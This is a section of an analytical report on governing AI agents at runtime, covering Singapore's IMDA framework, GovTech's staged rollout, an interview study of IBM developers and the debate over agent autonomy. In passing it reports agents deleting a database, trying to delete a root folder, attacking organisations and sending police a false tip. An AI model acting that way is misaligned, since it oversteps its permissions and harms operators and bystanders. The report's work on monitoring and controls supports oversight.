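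### Governing an agent while it runs

An agent's memory, tools and surroundings can change after it is assessed for launch, so several groups want organisations to govern the whole system while it runs instead of approving a model once.

Researchers, companies and government bodies that met in Singapore in May 2026 identified ten principles for managing agents. Three concern design: an agent should have only the access it needs (least privilege), a traceable identity and records that people can audit. Three concern testing and launch: the agent should be checked before use, resist attack and behave stably in groups. The other four are that people should be able to check the agent's behaviour as it runs, interrupt it, understand what it is doing and oversee it. Some of these practices are well established, but methods for managing groups of agents are still at the research stage.

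For monitoring, IMDA advises companies to set alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should pause the agent until a person has looked at it. Nobody should be able to delete the records of a failure. IMDA acknowledges that agents produce so many records that it is hard to find an important event in time. At PocketOS, where the deletion took about nine seconds, only automatic blocking would have been fast enough to stop it.

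Companies should also review an agent again when its model, tools or business setting changes. IMDA suggests a light review for a small change in instructions and a full one for a new model. Such a rule could have prompted AISI to reconsider open internet access before it tested more capable agents.

GovTech, Singapore's digital government agency, introduced coding agents in stages. It began in October 2025 with its own staff, low-risk systems and no connections to outside tools. During this stage, it built central monitoring and tested ways to connect agents to approved tools. It then began extending access to other government agencies, with contractors to follow. It also reduced approval requests by letting agents run some commands inside a sandbox. This is sensible because a sandbox limits the harm a mistake can do, so fewer actions need a person's approval.

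### What developers do about the risks

Written guidance works only if the people who build agents use it. Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* (2026). Each developer described a product's risks, ranked five of them, and mapped the causes, consequences and safeguards for one.

Developers worried most often about inaccuracy, which 19 of them mentioned, because errors can build up over a run. Sixteen worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of personal data or company secrets. Eight worried that agents would break their rules, which developers typically write into the prompt. One developer's IT agent had alarmed the security team by trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all the computer's files.

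Developers gave priority to risks that could damage the product's performance, drive away users or lead to legal violations, and paid less attention to effects such as job losses. They gave several reasons for postponing work on some risks.

| Reason for waiting | Developers who gave it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards take too much engineering work | 22 |
| The risk comes from another team's component or seems to be someone else's responsibility | 15 |
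| Safeguards make the agent less useful | 12 |
| Other business goals come first | 10 |
| There is too little time | 9 |
| Extra checks make the agent more expensive to run | 6 |

Singapore's framework is particularly relevant to the fifteen who mentioned responsibility, because it would have a company assign that responsibility in advance. One developer thought unpredictable results were the organisation's problem, and another depended on a tool whose owners did not see its security flaw as a priority. A list of roles would help the first developer know whom to ask, but the second would also need someone with authority over both teams.

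Many of the safeguards that developers did use made the product less like an agent. Fifteen fixed some of its actions or responses in advance, eight restricted its tools and seven required people to approve or revise its actions. One team replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow. This is probably right for some tasks, and it agrees with IMDA's advice that not every task needs an agent. But developers may resist safeguards that remove the feature they are trying to sell.

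Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because another language model did the checking. Ten lacked good ways to assess the risks, partly because public tests did not resemble their products.

All 35 participants worked for one company and had already dealt with such risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. The figures count how many people raised a point in an interview, not how often the problem occurs. Still, 11 participants ranked risks partly by the consequences of breaking regulations, including European law. This suggests that binding rules can lead a team to consider a risk when a voluntary framework might not.

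### Whether frameworks reduce incidents

No published study shows that adopting any of these frameworks reduces incidents. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated theirs empirically. The case studies in IMDA's framework describe sensible precautions, but they report savings rather than incident rates, so they don't show whether the precautions reduced harmful mistakes. Dayos cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year. A financial institution used an agent from Cyber Sierra to complete a security questionnaire in 15 minutes, down from more than 100 hours of work.

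By October 2026, Singapore's government agencies had received no reports of an unsupervised agent attacking their systems, according to Tan. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the framework works. Such attacks may be rare everywhere, and they can go unnoticed, as happened at two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents attacked.

Comparing companies that adopt a framework with those that do not would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to adopt it. A better study would introduce the framework in randomly chosen departments first and count incidents and agent runs in every department. GovTech introduced coding agents gradually in a similar way, but it started with lower-risk groups rather than choosing at random.

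The study would also have to be large. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes an incident and the framework halves this rate. The study would need about 470,000 runs with the framework and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. One company might not have that many comparable runs, so several might have to share their records. Counting near misses, such as blocked attempts to delete data, would give results sooner.

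The evidence for individual safeguards is better. Software caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did in Anthropic's approval experiment, and a note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 in reruns of its attack. A framework that leads companies to adopt such safeguards could plausibly reduce harm, but only if the companies install and maintain them properly.

### How much autonomy to allow

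In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risk to people. AISI's security test supports this concern, since in several cases only a watchful person stopped an agent from succeeding.

Requiring a person to approve every action can make a system less safe if the approval replaces a more reliable automatic check. This is a good argument against routine approvals, but a weaker one against Mitchell and colleagues, who mainly object to agents that can write and run code beyond preset limits. An agent can work for hours without approval and still be unable to leave its sandbox. Their position is most convincing as a demand to keep such limits, which is also easier to enforce than a rule about how closely a person must watch.

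IMDA, Dayos and GovTech would instead extend autonomy gradually. Most tasks do not need full autonomy, and a company can learn from minor, reversible mistakes before it risks more serious ones. People can also benefit from agents that handle simple requests well, which a general restriction might prevent.

The weakness of this approach is that success at one level may reveal little about the next. If an agent handled 1,000 password resets without an error, its failure rate on similar requests would probably be below 0.3 per cent, but this would not show how it would behave if it could change security settings. Commercial pressure also favours more autonomy. A company that expects to expand an agent's permissions should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would justify each expansion and what would lead it to reverse one.

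Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on institutions. They expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call for institutional reform and regard societal resilience as the most neglected defence. For agents, the best argument for resilience is that some will fail however strictly their autonomy is limited, so organisations need backups, trained staff and ways to report problems. These also help when a person or an ordinary program makes the mistake.

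Resilience helps most when someone notices the harm and can repair it. A company can restore a deleted database but can't undo a leak of medical records. The people at risk may also have no say in how a company uses its agents. For example, Philadelphia police could prepare for false tips in general, but only Anthropic could have stopped its agent from sending one.
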